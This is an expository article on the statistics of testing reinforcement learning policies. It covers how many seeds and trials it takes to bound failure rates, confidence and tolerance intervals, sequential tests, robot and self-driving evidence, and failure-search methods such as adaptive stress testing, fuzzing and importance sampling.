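The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, which is where any bad seeds would be. In the 50-machine example, the interquartile mean across the 25 runs is zero, as if every run had produced a perfect defence. Patterson and colleagues object that the measure hides rare catastrophic runs, which they found with DQN in nearly every environment they tried. On a simulated moon landing, some policies flew off into space and collected large penalties until time ran out. On a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately in every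 episode. Researchers who study rats sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, and they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to drop a run.

The designers of the interquartile mean intended it for pooling scores across games of very different difficulty, according to Patterson and colleagues, who agree that it makes sense there. Some Atari games, such as Pong, are almost trivial, and others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are almost impossible, so both kinds can distort an average over the whole set. This is a good reason to use the interquartile mean to rank algorithms over many games, but not to use it on a single task where one bad run could do serious harm. Even in a pooled comparison, the lowest quarter of runs, which the measure discards, may contain every run of a game that the algorithm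 cannot play. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each level, which keeps the bad runs visible.

No summary statistic can reveal bad runs that are missing from the data. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs were very poor. The chance that ten runs include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In their example of such a sample, the ten runs looked consistently good, and four of the methods for computing confidence intervals gave overly optimistic ranges that excluded the mean of a much larger sample. One very cautious method did include that mean, but telling two algorithms apart took as many as 1,000 runs with that method, compared with 30 with the bootstrap.

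They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task and 30 for a good estimate of the mean. But there is still a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no bad run, and a 21% chance that 30 runs will include none.

### How many seeds a worst-seed claim needs

Advice on the number of seeds ranges from a handful to thousands, partly because people use them for different purposes. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion when comparing the average performance of two algorithms. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, estimated that finding significant differences between many algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm on each task. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds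 and slowly after that, so they used ten. Ten seeds may be enough to estimate an average, but if 10% of runs fail, there is a 35% chance that ten seeds will show no failures.

A claim about individual future runs needs a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of outcomes with a stated confidence. The width of a confidence interval for the mean approaches zero as runs accumulate, but the width of a tolerance interval does not, because more data cannot remove the differences between runs. Patterson and colleagues construct a tolerance interval by taking percentiles of the observed runs and widening the range to allow for the limited number of runs. With 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, the confidence interval for the mean was already narrow, while the range meant to contain 90% of runs was much wider.

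For a worst-seed claim only the lower end matters, and the calculation is short. Suppose a developer has trained n seeds and wants to claim that at least a share q of future runs will do as well as the worst one so far, or better. Think of all the runs the algorithm could produce, ranked from best to worst, and call the top share q "good". If even one of the n runs falls outside the good group, the worst score is low enough for the claim to be true. The claim can therefore fail only if all n runs were good. For independent runs, the probability of that is qⁿ, so 95% confidence requires

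qⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln q.

For q = 0.9, the formula gives 28.4, so the developer needs 29 seeds. The developer needs 59 seeds for q = 0.95 and 299 for q = 0.99. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

| Seeds trained | Minimum share of future runs that match or beat the worst seed (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no bad run if 5% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 86% |
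| 5 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% |
| 29 | 90% | 23% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | almost 0% |

Like the worst test episode, the worst seed is informative only if the developer also reports how many were run. If a developer has trained five seeds and trains a sixth, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the new policy has a one in six chance of being worse than all the others. After 59 seeds, the chance is one in 60.

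If each run either passes or fails, similar reasoning gives a bound on the share of runs that pass. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, all 50 seeds of some variants reached the second phase of a task in most test episodes. The 95% interval for the chance that a new seed does so is 92.9% to 100%. The formula above gives a slightly higher lower bound, 94%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

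These bounds limit how often a future run will be worse than the worst one seen, but not how much worse it might be. They assume that future runs use the same code, settings and training environment, and that the developer has counted every run, including any that crashed or looked wrong. They also treat each run's score as exact, but if each score comes from only ten episodes, the lowest may belong to an average policy that had an unlucky test.

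### Seeds on real robots

A developer who plans to ship only one policy can train several and choose between them. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm that assembles parts. They found that policies from different seeds could behave very differently, and that some worked more reliably on the real arm. When the task was to put a peg in a hole, some policies had learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation, but it was prone to failure on the real arm because it requires precise timing and an accurate gripper.

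A simulated success rate would not reveal that weakness. Yin and colleagues therefore added random noise to each policy's actions in simulation and chose the seed that succeeded most often. They report that the success rate under noise correlates well with performance on the real arm, but they give no figure. The method makes sense for failures due to imprecise movement, but there is less reason to expect it to predict other failures, such as those due to bad lighting.

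Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared seeds on a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The policies were trained by imitation learning, which copies recorded human demonstrations rather than learning by trial and error, so every seed had exactly the same data. With 100 demonstrations, one seed of the Diffusion Policy method succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. Cowling retested the failed policy and it again scored 0 of 10, so bad luck in testing probably doesn't explain the failure.

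The failure was not tied to the seed number. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had scored zero produced a policy that succeeded 7 times out of 10, while the other seed's policy succeeded 3 times. When Cowling repeated the test six days later, the policy that had succeeded 7 times succeeded only twice.

Changes like that make it hard to tell whether a low score is due to the training seed or to variation between tests. Across twelve pairs of repeat tests, the same policy's score differed by an average of 2 points out of 10. Cowling concludes that two scores out of ten have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the difference between 6 and 0 is only just convincing, and the second score of 0 makes the evidence much stronger.

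Seeds mattered more for some methods than for others. Four seeds of SmolVLA, which starts from a pretrained model, scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of ten with 200 demonstrations. Most of the difference came from how often the arm failed to start moving, which happened in 8, 7, 4 and 0 attempts respectively. When the arm did move, the four policies had similar success rates. For ACT, which trains from scratch, Cowling found little evidence that seeds differed by more than chance, though ten attempts per policy were only enough to detect a large difference.

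### Why the best seed needs a new test

Suppose ten seeds produce policies that each have a true success rate of 70%, and a developer tests each policy ten times. The highest of the ten scores will be 9.0 on average, with an 80% chance of being 9 or 10. A developer who reports the highest score will therefore usually claim a success rate of at least 90% for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time. Choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality, so the chosen policy tends to score lower when it is tested again.

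Choosing the policy with the top score is still sensible, because if the policies do differ, it is probably one of the better ones. But the developer should then test it on new episodes and report only the new result. If the result is disappointing and the developer moves on to the runner-up, and so on until a policy passes, the developer is again selecting for luck.

Cowling's study includes a similar case, but the choice was between training methods, not seeds. In a pilot, a policy trained with one method of adapting a large pretrained model scored 9 out of 10, and Cowling chose that method for the main experiment. Another policy, trained separately with the same method and demonstrations, scored 6 and then 8. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Cowling excluded the pilot policy from the main results because its score had influenced the choice of method.

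The same bias has affected published comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues found that some researchers had reported the highest score from several runs, or from several evaluations during one run, instead of the average score at the end of training. Published figures had put an algorithm called CURL ahead of its rival, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with a similar procedure from the work on CURL, its scores rose far above those published for CURL. The effect is also a serious problem in finance, where a firm may choose among many backtests.

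Selecting the best of several policies also changes what a worst-seed claim describes. If a firm trains ten policies every month and ships the best, it needs to know how reliable the whole procedure is, including the selection step. Each repetition yields only one shipped policy, so to claim with 95% confidence that 90% of future shipped policies will match or beat the worst one so far, the firm would need 29 repetitions, or 290 training runs, with a new test of each winner. It would usually take less work to test each month's chosen policy on enough new episodes to show that the policy itself rarely fails.

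## How many trials are needed to show a low failure rate

Suppose a tester runs a finished policy for n episodes and k of them fail. The tester must first define failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret, counts an episode as failed if the policy either misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget. It uses both conditions because a policy that ended every episode immediately would look perfectly safe if only cost counted.

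### Tests with no failures

The calculation is the same as for the worst seed, with episodes in place of training runs. If episodes are independent, a policy that fails with probability p gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure probability to rule out | Episodes needed if none fail | Episodes needed if one fails |
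|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

For small p, the formula is close to n = 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Solving for p gives the "rule of three": after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. A hundred episodes without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Policy A, which fails in 1% of episodes, would complete 100 episodes without a failure in 37% of tests.

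Running this many trials is manageable in a fast simulator but not on hardware. If an episode takes one minute, 29,956 episodes take about three weeks of continuous running. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests of robot manipulation policies often consist of 10 to 60 trials. Sixty trials without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 5%, and ten show only that it is below 26%.

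### Tests with some failures

When k is above zero, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the bound. It finds the value of p at which a test would produce k or fewer failures exactly 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes from n. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure bound again. For 100 episodes, the upper bound is 3.0% with no failures, 4.7% with one and 6.2% with two. The last column of the table comes from the same equation.

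Many people instead use a normal approximation. If p̂ = k/n is the observed failure rate, the approximate 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald interval works well when a test contains many failures and many successes. GS and colleagues reject it for safety claims because it is unreliable when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Its margin of error depends on the observed rate, so a test with no failures gives an interval from 0% to 0%. With one failure in 100, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, because the formula is symmetric around the observed rate even though a failure rate cannot be negative. In repeated 100-episode tests of policy A, these "95%" intervals would contain the true rate only 63% of the time.

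The Wilson interval fixes most of this by calculating the margin from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It consists of every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 attempts out of 10, and let p be its true success rate. The 95% Wilson interval contains every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. With p̂ = 1 and n = 10, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 0.384p, so p is at least 1/1.384 and the interval is 72% to 100%. Ten successes in a row are therefore compatible with a robot that fails more than a quarter of the time.

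The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result is 69% to 100%. It is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, while the Wilson interval has roughly 95% coverage on average and can fall below that for particular rates. The guarantee is worth the extra width if the interval will support a safety claim.

### How the calculation goes wrong

These bounds all assume that the trials are independent, that they test the same policy, that the tester fixed the stopping rule in advance, and that test conditions match the conditions of use. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate may be well above the bound.

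Trials are correlated if they share something that affects the outcome. Suppose a robot completes 300 episodes without failing, ten on each of 30 room layouts. If the layout alone determines whether the robot fails, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Usually the layout only partly determines the outcome. A common approximation of the number of independent trials is the number of episodes divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per layout and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same layout. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 episodes are equivalent to about 107 independent trials.

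GS and colleagues avoid the problem in simulation by resetting to a new random state and drawing fresh noise before every episode. It is harder to avoid on hardware, where every trial in a session may share the same lighting and camera position. One of Cowling's robot-arm scores dropped sharply after six days, so it would be risky to run all the trials in one afternoon.

Changing the policy restarts the count. Suppose a policy passes 250 episodes and then fails, so the developer fixes the fault and runs 49 more episodes without a failure. Only those 49 count toward the new version's failure rate, not all 300, so the upper bound is 5.9%. The fix may have introduced new faults that the earlier episodes could not have revealed. The same applies to a policy that keeps learning while in use.

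A tester can also go wrong by stopping when the results look good. According to the table, a tester can rule out a 1% failure rate by running 299 episodes with no failures or 473 with at most one, but must choose between these before starting. Suppose the tester plans to run 299 episodes but extend the test to 473 if one fails. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Extending the test after further failures raises the chance more, and with no limit on extensions, such a policy will eventually pass.

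Test conditions that differ from use are a more basic problem, because more trials do not help. If a delivery robot never fails in dry weather but fails on 20% of trips in the rain, it can pass any number of dry trials. If it rains on a tenth of real trips, the robot will fail on 2% of them. More generally, if p is the bound from the test and u is the share of real use that falls outside the tested conditions, the overall failure probability could be as high as

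(1 − u)p + u.

To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the developer would need good evidence that less than 0.1% of real use falls outside the tested conditions, or separate evidence about how the policy performs outside them.

### Sequential tests

Trials take time and money, so testers have good reason to stop early. Sequential tests let them check the results after every trial without raising the chance of a false claim above the stated limit.

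Snyder and colleagues developed one for deciding whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. It works like a bet. The tester starts with a score of X = 1 and runs both policies once per round. If r_new and r_old are the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester updates the score to

X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)),

where ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the tester must choose before seeing the results of the round. When X reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

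If the new policy is no better, the bets lose money or break even on average, whatever the tester's strategy. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of X ever reaching 20 to at most 1/20, however long the test continues. With ξ = 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged, so eight wins without a loss are enough for X to reach 20. The method adjusts ξ as results come in, betting more when the evidence favours the new policy.

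Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to recorded trials of two policies on five simulated and five real manipulation tasks. The full data set had 200 trials per policy for each simulated task and 50 for each real one. When trials were scored only as successes or failures, the tests needed 25–35% fewer trials in simulation and 16–25% fewer on hardware. When the scoring gave partial credit for completing some steps of a task, the reductions were about 70% in simulation and 45% on hardware.

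These savings depend on how many trials the tester would otherwise have run, and Snyder and colleagues describe the choice of 50 hardware trials as arbitrary. The savings also come mainly from tasks where one policy is clearly better. On one simulated task and one real one, no method reached a conclusion before the trials ran out. Partial credit also measures something different from the success rate, because a policy can make more progress on average without completing the task more often.

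Sequential tests cannot make it much easier to show that failures are rare. The same betting method can test the hypothesis that a policy fails at least 1% of the time. If the policy is likely to fail about 0.2% of the time, the tester can multiply X by 0.998/0.99 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure, stopping when X reaches 20. This takes 373 episodes with no failures, and each failure adds about 200. The fixed test needs only 299 clean episodes, but the sequential test remains valid if the tester continues after a failure. No valid test at this confidence level can accept a policy after fewer than 299 clean episodes, because it would accept a policy that fails 1% of the time with probability above 5%. Sequential tests save more episodes when a policy is bad, because the tester can reject it early.

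### Certificates for actor-critic policies

PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, gives a more elaborate guarantee by bounding how much worse a trained predictor will do on new data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applied it to actor-critic policies. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward.

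Tasdighi and colleagues trained policies on five simulated locomotion tasks, froze them and ran each for 100 episodes. They trained a separate network on these episodes to predict the policy's discounted return from a given state. They then calculated an upper bound on the network's mean squared error and checked it against another 100 episodes.

A network usually makes smaller errors on the data used to train it than on new data, and the bound has to allow for this. In PAC-Bayes theory, the predictor is a probability distribution ρ over many possible networks. The bound becomes looser the further ρ moves from a starting distribution ρ₀, which the tester must choose without looking at the data. The standard version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

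kl(L̂ ‖ L) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

Here L̂ is the average error on N data points and L is the expected error on new data, both between 0 and 1. KL measures how far ρ is from ρ₀, and kl is the same measure applied to L̂ and L. Tasdighi and colleagues divided the 100 episodes into six parts and used the distribution fitted to each part as the starting distribution for the next, so that ρ would not have to move far at the last step.

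For fully trained policies, the bounds were about 1.5 to 3 times the error in the check episodes. They were much looser for some policies from early in training. For one hopping robot, the bound was 1.6 and the measured error was 0.004, on a scale normalized by the maximum return. The paper's tables also give reason to doubt the value of splitting the data into six parts, because a simpler method that split it once gave a tighter bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies.

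The certificate limits the error in predicting return, not the failure rate. A robot that falls over at the same point in every episode has a predictable return, so it could get an excellent certificate. The theorem also assumes independent data points, but the data points here are states from the same episodes. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state, which reduces the correlation without removing it.

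Counting failures is a better way to bound the failure rate of a fixed policy than using the PAC-Bayes formula. If 100 episodes had no failures, the PAC-Bayes formula applied to the failure rate would give an upper bound of 5.8% at best, compared with 3.0% from the zero-failure calculation. The PAC-Bayes bound is looser because it allows for fitting a predictor to the data, which a tester who only counts failures does not need to do.

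### Guarantees for policies that face new tasks

A warehouse robot may have to work in many buildings, and its developer wants to know how well it will do in the next one. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this case. The bound assumes that the test tasks and future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown, and that episodes within each task are independent.

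The tester draws n tasks, runs the policy for m episodes on each, and calculates a lower confidence bound on its average performance on each task. Clopper–Pearson provides this bound when outcomes are successes or failures, and another method is used for returns. The tester then counts how many of the bounds fall below a required level B. From this count, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy's average performance on a new task will be at least B. This lower bound allows for a few of the task bounds being wrong.

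The experiments covered a grid world, two locomotion tasks with varying body size and mass, and a navigation task with varying instructions. They used 50 to 200 tasks and 100 to 1,000 episodes per task, at 99% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues compared the resulting bounds with estimates from 10 million episodes per environment. The bounds were all below these estimates, as they should be, and usually close to them.

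The bounds cannot show that bad tasks are very rare. With the settings in these experiments, a policy that clearly met the required level on all 200 test tasks would get a guarantee for only about 93% of new tasks. With 50 test tasks, the figure would be about 80%. Running more episodes per task would not raise these limits, because they come from the small number of tasks.

The guarantee also concerns average performance within a task. A robot could meet a required success rate of 95% in a new warehouse and still cause a serious accident in one of the failed episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues consider the average suitable for a robot that works in one warehouse for a long time, but not for medical decisions where a single failure is unacceptable. To bound the chance of failure in the next episode on a new task, the tester needs independent pairs of tasks and episodes, with only one episode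 per task. The number of tasks needed then equals the number of trials in the zero-failure table.

### The driving-mileage argument

All of these methods run into the same objection, which is that some failure rates are too low to establish by direct testing. The best-known version concerns self-driving cars, and it applies however the developer trained the driving system. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

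ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same 100 cars would need about 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would show that a fleet matched human drivers on that measure.

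*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 paper, criticizes RAND and others for using the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial calculation. The inaccuracy matters little when the expected number of deaths is 96, but it does matter for real fleets with only a few serious crashes, where an exact method is easy to use.

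By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The exact 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

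The comparison still depends on the benchmark. Waymo adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive, but warns that no perfect comparison exists, partly because police records miss some human crashes. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to city roads mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence about driving on those roads but provides little evidence about driving elsewhere.

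The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles in the zero-failure calculation, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The national death rate also covers rural roads, freeways and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. The zero-failure calculation also assumes the driving system stays the same. If a company drove 4 million miles a week and replaced its software every three months, each version would cover about 52 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only rule out death rates more than five times the human rate.

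Real-world operation can show that a system is dangerous much sooner than it can confirm that it is safe. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet with ten times the human death rate would have a fatal accident about every two weeks. Driving 275 million miles would take 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take 42 years, with the public sharing the roads with the cars throughout.

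Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone and would need other methods. Methods that seek out rare failures can need far fewer trials, but they rely on further assumptions about how the failures occur. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain even with other methods, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence accumulated.

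## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Most methods for finding rare failures search for conditions in which the policy is likely to fail, instead of drawing test conditions at random. Uesato and colleagues distinguish two uses for these methods: failure search, which looks for any failure so that a developer can study and fix it, and risk estimation, which measures how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

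A search that finds a failure proves that the policy can fail, at least in the simulator. Finding no failure proves little, even after ten thousand attempts to cause a crash, because the search may have been poor. The bounds in the previous section assume that the tester draws episodes at random from the conditions of use, so they don't apply to a search.

### Adaptive stress testing

One way to search is to train a second reinforcement learning agent to make the first one fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let this agent control the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward has three parts:

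- a bonus if the episode ends in a failure
- a penalty of d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft
- log p(x | s) at every step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s.

The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the agent looks for the most likely way to cause a failure. Without this term, many of the results would be useless, because a collision is almost always possible if an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment.

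The distance penalty helps the agent learn before it has caused any failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that an agent without this penalty may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm for tasks with very rare rewards, to find failures without the penalty in a simulated pedestrian crossing.

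Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a warning, so the pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

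The 18% figure is not an estimate of the risk. Another version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters.

The same approach can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran the prototype and its predecessor in parallel and rewarded the agent for causing a failure in the prototype but not in its predecessor. A developer who retrains a policy could use this to look for faults that the old policy did not have.

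Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, stress-tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tests add errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.15%. A trained stress-testing agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the errors that brought the truck closest to a collision, caused collisions in 3.1% of runs.

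The generative model may have been more useful than the stress-testing agent, although it found fewer collisions. Its collisions were more varied, and they involved sensor errors about as likely as those in the random runs. The agent's collisions were mostly variations on one pattern and needed much less likely errors. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have stopped. In four of the generative model's nine collisions, it would have had to brake harder than its brakes allow, and they attribute the other five to the planner.

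### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing comes from software engineering. It runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs, often slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and records which inputs make it crash. For a policy, the input is a starting condition or a configuration of the environment. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks: MountainCar, the two-legged robot BipedalWalker, and the driving simulator CARLA. They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times.

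Some configurations are impossible for any policy, and counting crashes in them would exaggerate the number of faults. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash as a fault only if a separately trained policy succeeded in the same configuration. This check is conservative because it also discards faults that both policies share.

| Method | MountainCar: crashes (share of tests) | BipedalWalker: crashes (share of tests) | CARLA: crashes (share of tests) |
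|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, although its CARLA result varied widely between repetitions. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, ahead of four purpose-built fuzzers, mostly because it ran episodes faster. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had three times the crash rate of random testing, but random testing ran more than three times as many episodes. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies often left random testing out of their comparisons.

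These policies also failed fairly often under random testing, at rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%. Random testing would take much longer to find failures in a more reliable policy. It completed 2,377 CARLA tests in 12 hours, and at that speed it would need about 23 days on average to find a failure that occurs once in 110,000 episodes.

Many crashes can come from a few faults. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting input or the path to the crash differed. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into 2 groups, random testing's 157 into about 6, and G-Model's 188 into about 10. The starting inputs that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so a developer who uses one fuzzer and fixes everything it finds will probably leave many faults in place.

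Fixing the faults can also create new ones. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy separately on each method's crashes. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. The failure rate in 1,000 random configurations went from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference of three failures that could easily be chance. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, but retraining on them reduced the number that every method found, by 2% to 80%.

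### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues' 2018 method can both search for failures and estimate their frequency. It starts from the difficulty that a good policy fails too rarely for a tester to learn what its failures have in common. Earlier versions of the same policy failed much more often, and the developer has usually already run them during training. The search has three steps:

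1. Record the starting condition of each training episode, which version of the policy was in use, and whether it failed.
2. Train a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, run the final policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until it fails.

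The third step is efficient because making a prediction takes far less computation than running an episode. Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 conditions for each driving episode and 10,000 for each episode in which a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling.

They tested five policies on each task. In the median case, the humanoid failed about once in 110,000 random episodes, while the guided search found a failure within 33. In driving, random testing took 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the guided search took 5. The humanoid's training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test of the same length would still have had about a 7% chance of finding no failures. Random search took an average of 77 hours of computing time to find one humanoid failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

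Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures quickly, but it found none for one humanoid policy, which had learned to handle those conditions and still failed in others.

The method works only if earlier versions of the policy fail in similar ways to the final one. The predictor only has to rank conditions from easiest to hardest for the search, so it doesn't need to estimate how often the final policy fails. But if the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the older data won't contain any examples of it.

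### From a search to a failure rate

Importance sampling turns results from deliberately difficult tests into an estimate for ordinary use. Let p(x) be the probability density of starting condition x in use, and q(x) its density in the test. If C is 1 when an episode fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(Xₜ)Cₜ, where W(x) = p(x)/q(x).

W is the importance weight. If a condition is ten times as common in the test as in use, each failure under that condition counts as one tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but it is very noisy if q is poorly chosen.

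If f(x) is the probability that the policy fails from condition x, the variance of the estimate depends on

∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx.

The choice of q that makes this as small as possible is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x).

Relative to how often they occur in use, conditions with a 1% chance of failure therefore get ten times as many tests as conditions with a 0.01% chance, although they are a hundred times as likely to fail. Testing in proportion to f itself would leave too few episodes for the safer conditions, and a single failure there would carry a very large weight in the estimate.

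In practice, f is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues substitute the predictor for it. They draw a condition at random from those that occur in use and keep it with probability √f(x); otherwise, they discard it without running the policy. Each kept condition has weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary conditions.

This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. The 34-fold reduction for the humanoid is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing.

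The method also helps a developer choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. The guided method chose a policy less than a third as likely to fail as one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

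### Failures in places that look safe

Suppose that 1% of conditions are hard, that the policy fails in 1% of episodes in hard conditions, and that it never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.01%, so random testing finds one failure per 10,000 episodes on average, while testing only in hard conditions finds one per 100. Hard conditions are 100 times as common in the second test as in use, so the tester weights each failure by 0.01. The estimate is then 1% × 0.01 = 0.01%, which equals the overall failure rate.

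Now suppose that the policy also fails in 0.01% of episodes in the other 99% of conditions, and that nobody suspects this. The true failure rate is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000199,

or about 0.02%. It has nearly doubled, but the estimate is still 0.01%. More episodes make the confidence interval narrower without moving it towards the truth.

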